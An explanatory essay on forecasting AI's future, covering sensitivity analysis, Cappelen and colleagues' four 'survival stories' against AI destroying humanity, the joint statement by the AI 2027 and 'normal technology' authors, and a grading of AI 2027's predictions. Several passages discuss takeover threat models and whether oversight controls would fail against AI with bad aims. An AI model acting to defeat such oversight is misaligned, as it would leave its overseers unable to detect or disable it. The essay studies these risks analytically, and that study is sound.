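The entry that most affects the answer is how much AI speeds up programmers now. Changing it from a factor of 1.2 to 4 shifts the answer by nearly twenty months. Raising the threshold for full automation from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, though people argue about that threshold at length. Companies could measure the present speedup with better experiments. The estimate of 4 may be too high because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR thought its own estimate of 1.2 was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

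Changing entries one at a time can miss those that matter mainly in combination. Suppose each of the nine directors approves the adviser's candidate with a probability of 0.6, which gives the candidate a 73% chance of a majority. If the rules required six votes instead of five, the chance would be 48%. If the finance director and two allies were certain to vote against, it would be 23%. With both changes, it would be about 5%, because the candidate would need all six remaining votes. It would be 15% if each change reduced the chance by the same proportion as it did alone. After changing entries one at a time, a writer should therefore change the most important ones in pairs.

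### Sorting disagreements by how humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, have a method for finding the step on which people disagree. Either premise of their argument, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity, can fail in two main ways, so there are four ways to survive:

- Technical plateau. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
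- Cultural plateau. Humanity bans the research.
- Alignment. Powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight. People reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of doing so.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that each fails if the ones before it have failed, and multiply the results. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of success gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. Someone who gives each 90% gets 0.01%, and at 10% the result is about 66%. A ninefold difference in the chance of failure at each step thus produces a several-thousandfold difference in the chance of destruction.

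Estimating each way to survive separately is more useful than the total probability of destruction. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that AI will hit a technical barrier and gives each of the other three ways to survive only 10%. The engineer's chance of destruction is about 7%, close to that of the person who gave all four 50%. If both then learn that there is no technical barrier, the engineer's figure rises to 73% and the other person's to only 12.5%. People with similar totals may also want different policies, because someone who relies on a ban will want to use AI accidents to win support for it, while someone who relies on oversight will concentrate on preventing accidents.

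Cappelen and colleagues think the chance of destruction is at least 5%. They note that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%. But their arithmetic has the same weakness as a long takeover story, in the opposite direction. Adding a fifth way to survive with a 50% chance would halve the risk, and they leave other survival stories for the reader to add. Their figures also cover a few thousand years and count severe loss of human autonomy as destruction, so they aren't comparable with a forecast of extinction this century.

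### Where the rival forecasters agreed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by people on both sides of the best-known dispute about AI's future. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, from the *AI 2027* team, wrote it with Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. At a two-day workshop that July, some of the group had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

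Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI will be a more or less normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They also agreed on some dates:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system may outscore the best humans on nearly all the tests that AI companies were then using.
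- In early 2029, the world will probably still look much as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs and no strong AGI.
- At the end of 2029, it would not be very surprising if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought strong AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. They think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long use in the real world. The two groups also disagree about safety. Both want controls that work even if an AI has bad aims, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect such controls to fail once systems become far more capable than people.

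Before the statement appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground is hard to find because the two positions rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, so combining half of each risks contradiction. They also wrote that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong about everything than slightly wrong. For similar reasons, they decline to write scenarios of 2035 or 2045. They think such forecasts make sense only to people who already hold the other view, and that people's choices could lead to radically different futures.

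The joint statement is consistent with this. It identifies a few years for which both theories make similar predictions, but offers no theory halfway between them. This overlap is useful for policy, and both sides want outside audits, whistleblower protection and no secret race to automate AI research. But it also means that ordinary progress before 2029 will do little to show which side is right.

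Rivals can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, so both sides were too cautious if mathematics counts as science.

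### How *AI 2027* has fared

The scenario came out in April 2025 with many dated claims, so people can now check its first twenty months. AI Futures Project has graded it twice. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, the group put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. The table compares some of the claims with what happened. The last two rows draw on Todd and on Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026).

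| Claim | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Its lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the leader, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
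| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| China merges its AI laboratories, starting in mid-2026 | Yes | No, as of December 2026 |

The scenario's predictions were most accurate on technology and money. AI Futures Project judged the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. It called the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, and Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, though AI Futures Project suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

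Other people's tallies are similar. In April 2026, the independent *AI 2027 tracker* sorted 53 predictions and found 27 confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 4 behind. The other 22 were only beginning to show or not yet testable. Some dangers had arrived early. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the comparable model does in the scenario. These counts depend on what the tracker's sole author chose to treat as a prediction.

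Progress has been slower than in the story, but that doesn't count heavily against its forecasters, who had chosen 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI and thought a later date more likely than not. Most other forecasters did worse. Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on world events, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. In a survey of over a thousand AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Some early doubters have partly changed their minds. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected AI to take longer to match the best programmers, wrote a year later that many of the story's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

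### What the record can show about the rest

AI Futures Project uses the score to move the rest of the story. Fully automated coding begins to turn into superintelligence in January 2027 in the story, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take

$$\frac{21}{0.65}\approx 32\ \text{months}$$

which is late 2027, and by the same method superintelligence arrives in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The pace of 75% that Kokotajlo preferred in August would bring fully automated coding in mid-2027. His separate forecasts have also moved both ways. They drifted later during 2025, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought his median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

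Rescaling assumes that the later part of the scenario works like the earlier part, only slower or faster, but AI Futures Project wrote that the two parts work differently. The claims for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend straight trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the trends bend upwards. A good score on the 2025 and 2026 claims is therefore only weak evidence about the later acceleration.

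One measure gives an early hint about the timing predicted in *AI 2027*. METR estimates the length of coding tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. The model behind *AI 2027* implied about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Todd wrote in October that about six hours looked on track, roughly a twentieth as long. In February, AI Futures Project had still found progress on this measure to be on pace with the model, so the gap seems to have opened where the predicted curve steepens. This counts against the predicted timing, but not decisively, because such long tasks are difficult to measure.

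A good record supports a theory only if rival theories predicted something else. If $R$ is the record so far, $T$ the view that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence and $G$ the view that change will stay gradual, then

$$\frac{\Pr(T\mid R)}{\Pr(G\mid R)}=\frac{\Pr(T)}{\Pr(G)}\times\frac{\Pr(R\mid T)}{\Pr(R\mid G)}$$

Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance for $T$ and 80% for $G$, and thinks the record had a 60% chance under $T$ and 50% under $G$. The chance of $T$ then rises only to 23%. This small change seems about right, since the two camps agreed about most of the near future. Someone who had expected AI to stall should change their mind more.

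The end of the story also depends heavily on politics, such as whether the American government slows the leading company down and whether China steals a model or negotiates. Nardo points out that Kokotajlo's record is weakest here. His 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, foresaw chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, but it also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and AI that shifted people's political views. He has since said he was "probably just wrong" about the persuasion. A forecaster's success in predicting what AI can do may not extend to predicting how people will respond to it.

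The predicted acceleration will be the easiest part of the later story to check. In *AI 2027*, AI help makes the leading company's algorithms improve ten times as fast by June 2027, 26 months after publication. At 75% of the story's pace, that would happen in early 2028. If AI were still only doubling the speed of research by then, the rescaled story would be wrong about its central mechanism, even if it had predicted revenue and test scores well. To find out, companies would need a better measure of the speed-up than surveys of their own staff.
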